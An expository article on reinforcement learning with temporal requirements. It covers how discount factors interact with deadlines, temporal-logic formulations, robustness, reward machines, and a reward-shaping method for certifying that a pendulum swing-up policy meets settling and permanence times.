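# Temporal specifications for reinforcement-learning policies and their relation to discounting

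## Policies, returns and discount factors

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total reward. A temporal specification is a requirement about when things must happen, such as reaching a state before a given time, staying there for a given period, or never entering a certain region. Engineers tend to state their goals as such requirements. Most learning algorithms instead maximise a sum in which later rewards count for less, and it is not obvious that maximising this sum meets the requirement.

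A standard test problem shows the gap. A rigid rod, one metre long and one kilogram in mass, hangs at rest from a pivot driven by a motor. The motor must swing the rod upright within 500 time steps and hold it there until step 1000. *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) applies a learning algorithm to this task. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, according to *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), so the deadline falls after 25 seconds. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, because gravity alone accelerates the rod at 15 radians per second squared when it is horizontal, while the motor's full torque alone would accelerate it at only 6. The motor therefore has to swing the rod back and forth until it rises high enough.

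After each step the learner receives one number: minus the squared angle from upright, minus a tenth of the squared angular velocity, minus a thousandth of the squared torque. Hanging still earns about −9.87 a step and standing still upright earns 0. Swinging fast through the bottom earns less than hanging there, so the way to better rewards leads through worse ones. The number 500 appears nowhere in the formula. (This is the simulator's standard reward; De Lellis and colleagues go on to add bonuses and penalties for the sake of the deadline.)

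### States, policies and values

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states x, a set of actions u, transition probabilities P(x′ | x, u) for the next state x′, and a reward function r(x′, x, u). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The pendulum's state therefore has to include the angular velocity as well as the angle, since the motion of a rod passing through the horizontal depends on whether it is rising or falling. The state does not include the time. The action is the torque.

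A policy π is a rule that chooses an action. In the most general definition, which Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use, it takes in the whole history so far and gives a probability for each action. Most learning algorithms look for something simpler, a function π(x) of the current state alone. Running a policy produces a trajectory x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, x_2 and so on, and each arrival at a new state x_k brings a reward r_k. The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum

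J = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … = Σ_{k≥1} γ^(k−1) r_k,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The pendulum obeys deterministic equations, so a deterministic policy gives a single return from a given start. Where chance plays a part, the learner maximises the average. The value function records that average for every starting state: V_π(x) is the expected return from x under π. It obeys a recursion, because everything after the first reward in J has a common factor of γ:

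J = r_1 + γ (r_2 + γ r_3 + …).

The bracket is the return of the trajectory that starts one step later. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation,

V_π(x) = Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, π(x)) [ r(x′, x, π(x)) + γ V_π(x′) ],

or, in words, the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of wherever the system lands. For the best achievable values, V_opt, the action is whichever makes the right-hand side largest:

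V_opt(x) = max_u Σ_{x′} P(x′ | x, u) [ r(x′, x, u) + γ V_opt(x′) ].

The sum after "max" is the action value Q(x, u), the value of taking u now and acting optimally afterwards. A learner that knows Q needs no model of the system, because in each state it takes the action with the largest Q.

*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recalls that, when there are finitely many states and actions, this last equation has exactly one solution, and a deterministic policy that applies the same rule at every step attains it. Letting the policy depend on the time step would not improve it, because the return from step 2 onward has the same form, with the same γ, as the return from step 1, so the remaining problem looks the same however much time has passed.

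### What the discount factor means

In the simplest interpretation, γ is an exchange rate between future and present rewards, so a reward of 1 that arrives n steps from now is worth γⁿ today. Economists use γ to describe a person's patience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Koopmans, who in 1960 derived discounting from two assumptions, impatience and stationarity. Stationarity means that preferences depend on how far off a reward is, not on the calendar date. Preferences that depend on a deadline violate this assumption because a deadline is a calendar date.

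The same weights arise without any impatience if every reward counts in full but the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever the controller does. The chance that it is still running after n steps is γⁿ, so a reward n steps away enters the expected total with weight γⁿ. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, cite Puterman's textbook for this identity, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) cites an earlier appearance in Derman's work of 1970. For the pendulum with γ = 0.99, the learner optimises as if each step had a one in a hundred chance of ending the run, in which case only about one run in 150 would last the 500 steps to the deadline. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) runs the calculation in the other direction,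 for an industrial process that takes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.999998.

The identity holds only on average, because the total under random stopping varies from run to run while the pendulum's discounted return is fixed. The identity also requires the stopping probability to be constant and known. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that real breakdowns often depend on the state or action, which a single γ cannot capture. If the probability is constant but unknown, the weights are no longer exponential. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) assumes a gamma-distributed belief about the stopping rate and derives hyperbolic weights, (1 + t/β)^(−α), which have a much longer tail than any γⁿ.

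One can also read γ as a length of time. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. This is also the average running time under the stopping interpretation, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or five seconds in the pendulum example. The term is loose, since about 37% of the total weight lies beyond those 100 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter version, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight, which is log ε / log γ rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, this is 459 steps.

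The weights at delays that matter for the pendulum are easy to calculate:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.000027 | about 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps (5 s) | 0.37 | 0.0066 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 1000 steps (50 s) | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

With γ = 0.9, the deadline has practically no effect. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so a term of 10⁻²³ is lost when added to a number of normal size. Each entry γⁿ is also the share of the total weight that lies more than n steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 500 steps, including the whole holding phase, carries two-thirds of one per cent of the weight.

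These figures depend on how long a step lasts. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the discount factor is part of the objective and is not the sampling interval. Speeding up the control loop from 20 to 100 steps a second while leaving γ at 0.99 cuts the effective horizon from five seconds to one. Keeping it at five seconds requires a γ of about 0.998.

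### Why learners discount

Having the pendulum upright is just as desirable late in the run as early on. Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor artificial in such cases because it is part of the solution method, not the problem. Although discounting is very useful, *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) more bluntly calls it "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman".

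Discounting keeps the return finite. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no return exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. De Lellis and colleagues put the worst possible pendulum reward at about −16.27, so with γ = 0.99 every return lies between −1627 and 0, and a pendulum that hangs still forever has a return of −987. Without discounting, hanging still forever and holding the rod nearly upright with a small permanent error both have a return of minus infinity, so the return can't be used to rank them.

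Discounting also makes the Bellman equation solvable by repetition. Start from any guess V, put it into the right-hand side of the equation for V_opt, and take what comes out as the new guess. Write B for this operation, the Bellman operator. For any two guesses V and W,

max_x |BV(x) − BW(x)| ≤ γ max_x |V(x) − W(x)|.

When the updates of two guesses V and W are compared, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between V and W. Neither averaging nor picking the best action can increase the largest difference, so for γ < 1 the update is a contraction. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, and the guesses converge to the unique solution. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. This guarantee does not hold at γ = 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that it also fails for hyperbolic weights,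 because the ratio between successive weights rises toward 1.

A learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate values from samples, and here discounting allows a bound on how many. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. With N state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, about

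N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples suffice to get every optimal action value right to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. For the related job of finding a nearly optimal policy, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) lists how the power of 1/(1 − γ) came down over two decades, from seven to four to three. Going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 thus multiplies the bound by a thousand. Part of that is an artefact, because the values themselves can grow tenfold, and if the tolerated error grows with them the factor is only ten. Guarantees of this type, under the name of PAC learning (probably approximately correct), are a strong reason to stay with discounted sums. Alur and colleagues prove that for a goal as simple as "eventually reach this state", with no discount and no time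 limit, no algorithm has one.

Practical experience also favors discounting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports, as a general observation, that neural-network learners are more stable with a lower γ than with γ = 1, even when the task itself involves no discounting. The usual default is 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which describes training a network to tune a genetic algorithm while it runs, reports that larger values, chosen to help with long horizons, made learning less stable.

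### A step and a decay

A discounted reward shrinks smoothly with time, whereas a deadline separates success from failure at a single step. Suppose the learner must reach a goal within 500 steps, and its only reward is 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.99. The return is 0.605 if it arrives after 50 steps and 0.011 if it arrives after 450, a 56-fold difference between two runs that both meet the deadline. Arriving after 501 steps instead of 500 misses the deadline but lowers the return by only one per cent.

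With chance in play this can reverse the ranking of policies. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when an episode ends on success at step T and pays 1 there, its return is γ^T, so the learner maximises a probability of success weighted towards early success. Take a policy that reaches the goal after 100 steps half the time and otherwise never, and another that always reaches it after 400. The discounted scores are 0.183 and 0.018. The gambler wins ten to one, although the other policy never misses the deadline. (If every episode has the same length and the reward comes only at its end, γ multiplies all scores alike and does no harm.)

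When future costs are discounted, the optimal policy may never reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* gives an example on a line of six cells with the goal at one end. Starting from the other end, the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is 11.4 for moving to the goal and 10 for staying forever, so the optimal policy stays. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 14.6 and 100, so the optimal policy moves to the goal. Determining how large γ must be in general is harder.

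The requirement to keep the rod upright raises a further difficulty because it forbids every lapse, while a sum of rewards lets one reward make up for another. If each step in the goal region earns a reward of 1, leaving the region for a single step after 900 steps lowers the return by 0.0001. Reaching the region one step sooner at the beginning raises the return by more than that.

The obvious remedy is to weight the steps as the deadline does, fully up to some last step and not at all after it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats this as one more discount function, one that drops to zero, which γⁿ never does. The sum of rewards is then finite without any γ, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts the removal of the bias towards early rewards as a further advantage. The drawback is that the best action now depends on how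 many steps are left. In basketball, to use Dewanto and Gallagher's example, a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. In the pendulum's decision process, a rod hanging still at step 50 is in the same state as a rod hanging still at step 480. A policy that depends only on the state therefore applies the same torque to both, even though the first has more than twenty seconds left to swing up and the second has only one, which is not enough.

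## Writing "reach the goal in time and stay there" as a formal requirement

### The control engineer's definition

"Upright by step 500 and still upright at step 1000" needs an exact meaning before anyone can check a policy against it. De Lellis and colleagues give one for systems without randomness. They fix a goal region, a settling time k_s and a permanence time k_p. The first exit of a trajectory x_0, x_1, x_2, … is the first step k at which x_(k−1) lies in the goal region and x_k does not. If that never happens, the first exit is infinite. A trajectory is acceptable if

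1. x_k lies in the goal region for some k ≤ k_s, and
2. the first exit comes after k_p.

For the pendulum, k_s is 500 and k_p is 1000. The goal region contains every state less than 0.42 from (0, 0), where the coordinates are the angle from upright in radians and the angular velocity in radians per second. A rod that swings through the vertical at 2 radians per second is therefore outside the region.

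Both k_s and k_p count from step 0 of the trajectory. Condition 2 defines k_p this way, although De Lellis and colleagues introduce it as the time for which the state remains in the region, which sounds like a duration. If an engineer wants a stay of 500 steps and sets both k_s and k_p to 500, a rod that enters the region at step 500 and leaves at step 501 still meets the requirement. To guarantee a stay of d steps after an arrival at the deadline, k_p must equal k_s + d. For the pendulum, k_s = 500 and k_p = 1000, which guarantees 500 steps. A rod that arrives earlier must stay longer, for 900 steps if it enters at step 100.

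Condition 2 also rules out an early visit followed by an exit, even if the system returns in time. For example, a run fails if the rod enters the region at step 300, leaves at step 310, returns at step 400 and never leaves again. (De Lellis and colleagues mention acceptable sequences that exit and re-enter before k_s, but by their definition these exist only if k_p is smaller than k_s.) Some exits are unavoidable under any policy. A rod at rest 0.415 radians from upright is inside the region, but gravity accelerates it outwards at 6.05 radians per second squared and the motor can counter only 6, so the rod will fall out and that one visit makes the whole run unacceptable.

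### Linear temporal logic and its timed relatives

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite sequences. Its simplest statements are facts that hold or fail at each step, such as "inside", meaning that the state lies in the goal region. Formulas combine such facts with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with four temporal operators:

- next p: p holds at the next step;
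- p until q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that;
- eventually p: p holds now or at some later step;
- always p: p holds now and at every later step.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) notes that "until", "next", "not" and "or" are enough to write every LTL formula. For example, "eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p".

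LTL expresses the order of events well, but it is clumsy for deadlines. For example, "inside within 500 steps" becomes "inside, or next (inside, or next (inside, …))" with 500 nested nexts. The usual remedy is to attach time intervals to the operators. Koymans did this in metric temporal logic, and metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is a widely used fragment of it. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) outlines this history. "Eventually[a, b] p" means that p holds at some step between a and b steps from now, and "always[a, b] p" means that p holds at every step in that range. When time comes in whole steps, these operators add no expressive power to LTL, but they make the formulas short enough to read.

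The definition of an acceptable trajectory is now one line:

eventually[0, k_s] inside ∧ always[0, k_p − 1] (inside → next inside).

The part after ∧ ("and") requires that, at every step before k_p, if the state is inside the goal, it is also inside at the next step. The implication holds automatically while the state is outside, so this part requires nothing before arrival. The implication fails at step i exactly when the trajectory exits the goal at step i + 1.

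### Two other ways to write it

Someone starting from the English sentence might well write a different formula:

eventually[0, T] always[0, d] inside.

The fixed-stay formula requires an unbroken stay of d further steps in the goal to begin at some step no later than T. Earlier exits are allowed because one such stay is enough. If T = k_s and k_p = k_s + d, every acceptable trajectory also satisfies this formula, since it enters the goal at some step m ≤ k_s and remains there through step k_s + d, which is no earlier than m + d. The rod that came back at step 400 is a counterexample to the converse.

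The formula "eventually always inside" drops the numbers and requires only that from some step onwards the state never leaves the region. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* uses a related limit property, which requires that from every initial state, the distance to the goal set tends to zero with probability at least 1 − ε. A rod that needs a million steps satisfies this property, and so does one that keeps approaching the edge of the region without ever entering, because only the distance has to tend to zero.

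Three short trajectories separate the formulas. Let k_s = T = 3, d = 3 and k_p = 6.

| Steps spent in the goal region | Acceptable by the definition | eventually[0, 3] always[0, 3] inside | eventually always inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6, then outside for good | yes | yes | no |
| 1, then 3 onwards | no | yes | yes |
| 5 onwards | no | no | yes |

None of the three formulas passes every column. Which one is right depends on how bad it is to leave the region. If leaving means dropping a glass, the definition's strictness is appropriate. If a pendulum leaves, it can swing up again, so the fixed-stay formula seems closer to what people want.

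Other requirements allow different kinds of lapses. In an aircraft example from *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the airspeed error must stay within a tolerance throughout the final W seconds, with no restriction before then. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss a formula that requires the system to reach its target region eventually and, after that, to return within one time unit whenever it leaves.

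The definition and the fixed-stay formula are bounded. The definition can be checked after k_s or k_p steps, whichever is larger, and the fixed-stay formula after T + d steps. "Eventually always inside" is unbounded, and no finite recording can confirm or refute it, because the system might still leave or come back later. This difference affects which requirements a learner can learn to satisfy with a PAC guarantee and how to choose actions.

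So and colleagues show this with a two-state system in which the action chooses the next state, 0 or 1, and the requirement is "eventually reach 1". State 1 is always one move away, so postponing the move never lowers the best achievable result, and both actions have the same value at every step. A policy that takes a highest-valued action may therefore choose 0 forever and never reach 1. With a deadline, the two actions differ in value at the last permitted step, where only the move to 1 still succeeds. So and colleagues obtain this effect by adding a countdown timer to the state.

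### Robustness

A yes or no says nothing about how close the call was. Signal temporal logic (STL), which *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Maler and Nickovic (2004) and Donzé and Maler (2010), applies timed operators to real-valued signals and assigns each formula a number, its robustness. The sign gives the verdict and the size gives the margin. (Conventions differ at exactly zero. So and colleagues count it as satisfaction, while *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) draws that conclusion only from a positive score.)

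Computing a formula's score starts with a function that is positive where the basic fact holds, such as h(x) = 0.42 − (distance of x from upright rest) for the pendulum. "Not" flips the sign of a score, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum score over the steps it covers, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "Next" uses the score one step later.

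As an example, the trajectory in the middle row of the table is given invented margins h of −0.3, 0.05, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 at steps 0 to 5, and 0.4 from then on. For the fixed-stay formula, the best stay begins at step 3 and its smallest margin is 0.1, so the robustness is 0.1. The robustness of "eventually always inside" is 0.4. In the definition, "inside → next inside" means "not inside, or next inside", so its robustness at step i is the larger of −h(x_i) and h(x_(i+1)). At step 1 that is the larger of −0.05 and −0.1, which is −0.05. All the other terms are positive, so the robustness of the whole definition is also −0.05.

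The trajectory fails the requirement by 0.05, which is how far it entered the region during its brief visit at step 1. A slightly worse swing that stopped just short of the region would have passed.

Robustness depends on a whole stretch of the trajectory. A minimum over the past cannot be recovered from the present state, so a reward built on it is not Markov. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues use the score for evaluation and not as the reward. Midway through a run, robustness may not yet have a single value, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a robustness interval, which encloses every value that the rest of the run could still produce. In the example, the definition's interval lies entirely below zero from step 2 onwards, since nothing later can raise the score above −0.05. For "eventually always inside", the past has no influence,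 so if the dynamics are ignored, the interval still runs from about −8.2 to 0.42, the full range of h, after a million steps.

### Automata that monitor, and machines that pay

A program can check the definition without storing the trajectory. For k_s ≤ k_p, it needs a step counter and one of four labels:

- "Waiting" applies until the state enters the goal region. If the state is still outside at step k_s, the label changes to "failed".
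- "Holding" applies after entry. An exit at step k_p or earlier changes it to "failed", and being inside at step k_p changes it to "passed".
- "Passed" and "failed" are final.

This is an automaton, a device with limited memory that reads one observation per step and updates its memory by a fixed rule. An ordinary finite automaton has no separate counter, so it needs one state for each combination of label and step number, or about 1,500 states for the pendulum. A timed automaton keeps the four labels and adds a clock, and its transitions can have conditions on the clock's value.

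The definition needs only one clock because k_s and k_p both count from step 0. The fixed-stay formula needs a second clock that restarts at each entry. Wang and colleagues use a single global clock and acknowledge that this limits what their automata can express. Their grid-world experiments show how easy it is to mistake where a count starts. They describe a robot that must visit cell a between steps 5 and 10 and cell b between steps 15 and 20. But their formula for a is "always eventually[5, 10] a", which by their own semantics requires, at every step of an endless run, another visit to a between 5 and 10 steps later.

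Monitoring gives the learner information only if it affects the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed the reward machine for this purpose. Their *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states with an initial state, a rule for moving between states and a rule for assigning rewards. After each step of the environment, a labelling function lists the relevant events that just occurred. The machine's current state and this list determine the reward and the machine's next state.

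In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor. The machine starts in a state in which reaching the office earns 0. Picking up the coffee moves it to a second state, in which reaching the office earns 1 and ends the task. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward for reaching the office therefore depends on whether the robot has already picked up the coffee. But the reward is Markov given the pair (environment state, machine state), so ordinary learning algorithms apply. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's role as keeping just enough memory for this.

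Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the system has visited a state. It can count to 1000, but it needs a machine state for each number. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reward machines cannot express precise timing, and they add clocks to them. The clocks save machine states when delays are fixed numbers of whole steps, but when delays are real numbers, a finite list of counts no longer suffices. In one of their examples, a taxi must pick up its passenger before a clock passes 14, and the machine gives a higher reward if the taxi drives slowly. A monitor that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure cannot express this preference for slow driving.

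For the question of compliance alone, paying once is enough. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, let the automaton run alongside the environment and pay a fixed amount d_max when it first reaches an accepting state. Episodes have a maximum length, and there is no discounting. Every trajectory then has a total reward of either d_max or 0, so

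expected total reward = d_max × probability of acceptance,

and a policy with a higher expected reward is more likely to meet the requirement. The drawback is that early in training the learner may never see a reward at all, so Balakrishnan and colleagues add a second reward term for progress towards acceptance that leaves the best policies unchanged.

Discounting does not invalidate the equation for the definition if k_s ≤ k_p, because the monitor can confirm success only at step k_p, so γ scales the reward of every successful run by the same factor. With the fixed-stay formula, discounting again favours early success. If T = 500 and d = 500, a rod that arrives at step 100 can collect its reward at step 600, while one that arrives at step 500 must wait until step 1000.

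### What one can ask of a policy

De Lellis and colleagues call a policy acceptable from a given initial state if the trajectory it produces from there is acceptable. With deterministic dynamics, one simulation of 1000 steps is enough to check this for the pendulum. They started every run with the rod hanging at rest, so their successful runs don't show whether the policies are acceptable from other initial states.

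Checking whether the policy meets the requirement from every state in a set is much harder when the set is a continuum. Simulations can test only finitely many starting states, and extending the result to the states in between requires an argument about the dynamics.

When outcomes are random, a policy is usually judged by the probability that it meets the specification. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of about 90% for a robot on a 10 × 10 grid that moves as intended 80% of the time and observes its true cell 90% of the time. They also write that the policies meet the time bounds in all executions "by construction", but the 90% success rate contradicts this, since the automaton can detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent it. When the probability is estimated from runs, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a failure probability above 1% at 95% confidence.

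A success probability averaged over random starts can also hide a region from which the policy often fails. A policy that always succeeds from 95% of the starts and never from the rest scores 0.95, the same as one that fails 5% of the time from every start. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* avoids this by requiring its bound of 1 − ε to hold for each initial state.

Average robustness is a poor substitute for the probability of satisfying the requirement. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that maximising it may favour policies that do very well on a few trajectories and violate the requirement on many. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 0.4 in 40% of runs and −0.1 in the other 60%, while another always has a robustness of 0.05. The averages are 0.10 and 0.05, so maximising the average selects the first policy, which violates the requirement in most runs, over the second, which always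 satisfies it.

Sometimes no policy can comply, and De Lellis and colleagues give a simple test that detects some of these cases. Let δ be the distance from the initial state to the goal region, and H the greatest distance the state can move in one step. After k steps the state is at most kH from where it started. If

k_s < δ / H,

it cannot reach the region in time, and no acceptable policy exists.

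For the hanging rod, δ is π − 0.42, or about 2.72. In one step of 0.05 seconds, the angle changes by at most 0.4 radians, because the simulator caps the speed at 8 radians per second. The angular velocity changes by at most 1.05 radians per second in a step, when gravity and the motor act together at full strength. With angles measured around the circle, H is therefore at most about 1.12 and δ/H is at least 2.4, so the test excludes deadlines of one or two steps. Using the angle alone gives 2.72/0.4 = 6.8, which excludes deadlines of up to six steps, but six steps last only 0.3 seconds and the swing-up needs several swings back and forth.

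Passing the test therefore proves very little, and the test doesn't check whether the rod can stay in the goal region. If the goal is changed to a rod at rest in the horizontal position, a deadline of 500 steps still passes the test easily. But the motor is too weak to hold a horizontal rod against gravity, so no policy can keep it there.

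## Certifying a policy from a threshold on its discounted return

De Lellis and colleagues change only the reward of an ordinary discounted learner. The system receives a bonus for every step in the goal region and a penalty whenever it leaves. The reward contains no counter, automaton or deadline, and the policy still depends only on the current state, so timing enters only through the discount factor. If the system enters the region at step n and stays there, its discounted bonuses add up to a fixed multiple of γ^(n−1), so the arrival time can be calculated from the return.

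A trajectory can be tested by comparing its return with a threshold σ. If the bonus and the penalty are set correctly, every trajectory with a return above σ meets both the settling time k_s and the permanence time k_p. De Lellis and colleagues released the method as a preprint in November 2023, revised it in March 2024, and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology* later that year.

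### Three ways to fail

The reward for a step from x to x′ is the sum of a base reward r_b and a correction. The base reward can be any bounded function, including the pendulum's standard reward or zero. The correction is

- r_in, the bonus, if x′ lies in the goal region;
- r_exit, the penalty (a negative number), if x lies in the region and x′ does not;
- 0 otherwise.

U_in and L_in are the largest and smallest values of the base reward on steps that end inside the region, and U_out and L_out are the corresponding values on steps that end outside it.

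A trajectory can break the requirement by never entering the region, by entering too late, or by leaving too early. The proof computes the largest possible return for each kind of failure and chooses the constants so that none exceeds σ. It assumes that a step inside the region always gives at least as much reward as a step outside, or L_in + r_in ≥ U_out.

A trajectory that never enters earns at most U_out on every step. Its return is therefore at most U_out/(1 − γ), which gives the first condition:

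σ ≥ U_out/(1 − γ).

A trajectory that enters too late is outside at steps 1 to k_s. At best it enters at step k_s + 1, stays forever and earns the maximum throughout, so its return is at most

U_out (1 − γ^k_s)/(1 − γ) + (U_in + r_in) γ^k_s/(1 − γ).

Keeping this at or below σ puts a ceiling on the bonus:

r_in ≤ [σ(1 − γ) − U_out (1 − γ^k_s)]/γ^k_s − U_in.

With a bonus above this ceiling, a late arrival could make up for lost time by collecting bonuses forever.

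The last case is an exit at step k_p or earlier. The most profitable failure of this kind is inside the region at every step except one, and that one exit comes as late as possible, at step k_p, where discounting has shrunk the penalty the most. Its return is at most

(U_in + r_in) [1/(1 − γ) − γ^(k_p−1)] + (U_out + r_exit) γ^(k_p−1).

An earlier exit gives the penalty more weight, and further exits add further penalties, so both lower the return. Keeping the expression at or below σ gives the condition on the penalty:

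r_exit ≤ −U_out − { (U_in + r_in) [1/(1 − γ) − γ^(k_p−1)] − σ } / γ^(k_p−1).

Every trajectory that violates the requirement fails in at least one of these ways, so its return is at most σ. Any trajectory with a return above σ therefore satisfies the requirement. The argument does not depend on the equations of motion, so it holds for any sequence of states, including those the system could not produce.

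So far nothing prevents the test from being useless, because the constants might be such that no sequence at all gets above σ. An existence condition rules this out. A sequence that is inside from step 1 onwards returns at least (L_in + r_in)/(1 − γ), which exceeds σ if

r_in > σ(1 − γ) − L_in.

Together with the first condition, this also guarantees that a step inside the region gives at least as much reward as a step outside it. It doesn't guarantee that the system can reach the region that fast, and a rod that starts out hanging can't.

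### The case without a base reward

The conditions become much easier to read with r_b = 0. All four bounds are then zero, σ can be any positive number, and a trajectory that arrives at step n and never leaves has the return

r_in γ^(n−1)/(1 − γ).

The bonus has to satisfy

σ(1 − γ) < r_in ≤ σ(1 − γ)/γ^k_s.

When the bonus is at its upper limit, a trajectory that arrives at step k_s and never leaves has a return of σ/γ, which is above the threshold σ. If it arrives one step later, its return is exactly σ and it fails the test. The threshold therefore separates the last permitted arrival step from the first forbidden one. At γ = 0.99 the two returns differ by only one per cent, which is enough because the test compares exact values. A smaller bonus moves the cut-off to an earlier step, and just above the lower limit only a system that is inside from step 1 passes.

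For example, if k_s = 3, k_p = 6, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the largest permitted bonus is 0.1/0.729 ≈ 0.137, and the mildest penalty that goes with it is −0.492.

| Steps spent in the goal region | Return | Above 1? | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 onwards | 1.11 | yes | yes |
| 4 onwards | 1.00 | no | no |
| 1, then 3 onwards | 0.81 | no | no |
| 2 to 6, then outside for good | 0.24 | no | yes |

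In the last row, the system satisfied the requirement but still fell short of the threshold. It left at step 7, when leaving was allowed, but the reward depends only on the states before and after the step, so the penalty applies at step 7 just as it does at step 6. If this system left once and never came back, it would have to stay through step 20 to get above 1.

### How large the penalty gets

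An exit at step k_p enters the return with weight γ^(k_p−1), and the penalty has to be large enough to matter after that shrinkage. With no base reward and the largest permitted bonus, its required size is

σ [ γ^−(k_s+k_p−1) − γ^−(k_p−1) − (1 − γ) γ^−k_s ].

For the pendulum's deadlines, k_s = 500 and k_p = 1000, this works out as follows.

| γ | Bonus per step | Exit penalty | Penalty divided by bonus |
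|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.6 × 10²¹ σ | 3.9 × 10⁶⁸ σ | 5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 1.52 σ | 3.5 × 10⁶ σ | 2.3 million |
| 0.999 | 0.00165 σ | 1.76 σ | about 1,070 |

With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the penalty exceeds the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and neural-network software normally uses single precision. The last column is the relevant one because, without a base reward, σ only sets the units. Doubling σ doubles both the bonus and the penalty and changes nothing for the learner.

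A smaller bonus allows a smaller penalty, but the penalty remains large relative to the bonus. Suppose that, with γ = 0.99, the engineer sets the bonus so that the test passes only arrivals up to step 100. The bonus falls from 1.52 σ to 0.027 σ and the penalty from 3.5 million σ to about 40,000 σ, so the penalty for a single exit is still about 1.5 million times the bonus. The penalty includes the factor γ^−(k_p−1), about 23,000 here, whatever the bonus is.

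### Compliant trajectories that fail the test

The same penalty makes the test conservative. With γ = 0.99 and the largest bonus, a system that arrives at step 400 and never leaves has a return of 2.76 σ. A first exit at step m subtracts about 3.5 million σ × γ^(m−1), and the return stays above σ only if this is less than 1.76 σ. That requires γ^(m−1) to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the exit must come at step 1444 or later. The specification allows an exit from step 1001 onwards, so a system that first leaves between steps 1001 and 1443 fails the test even though it satisfies the specification.

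How much longer the system must stay depends on when it arrives. If it is inside from step 1, it needs no extra steps. If it arrives at step 100, it needs about 100 extra steps, and if it arrives exactly at the deadline, it needs 956. The number is so high at the deadline because the return without any exit is then only one per cent above σ, so even a small exit penalty would bring it below σ.

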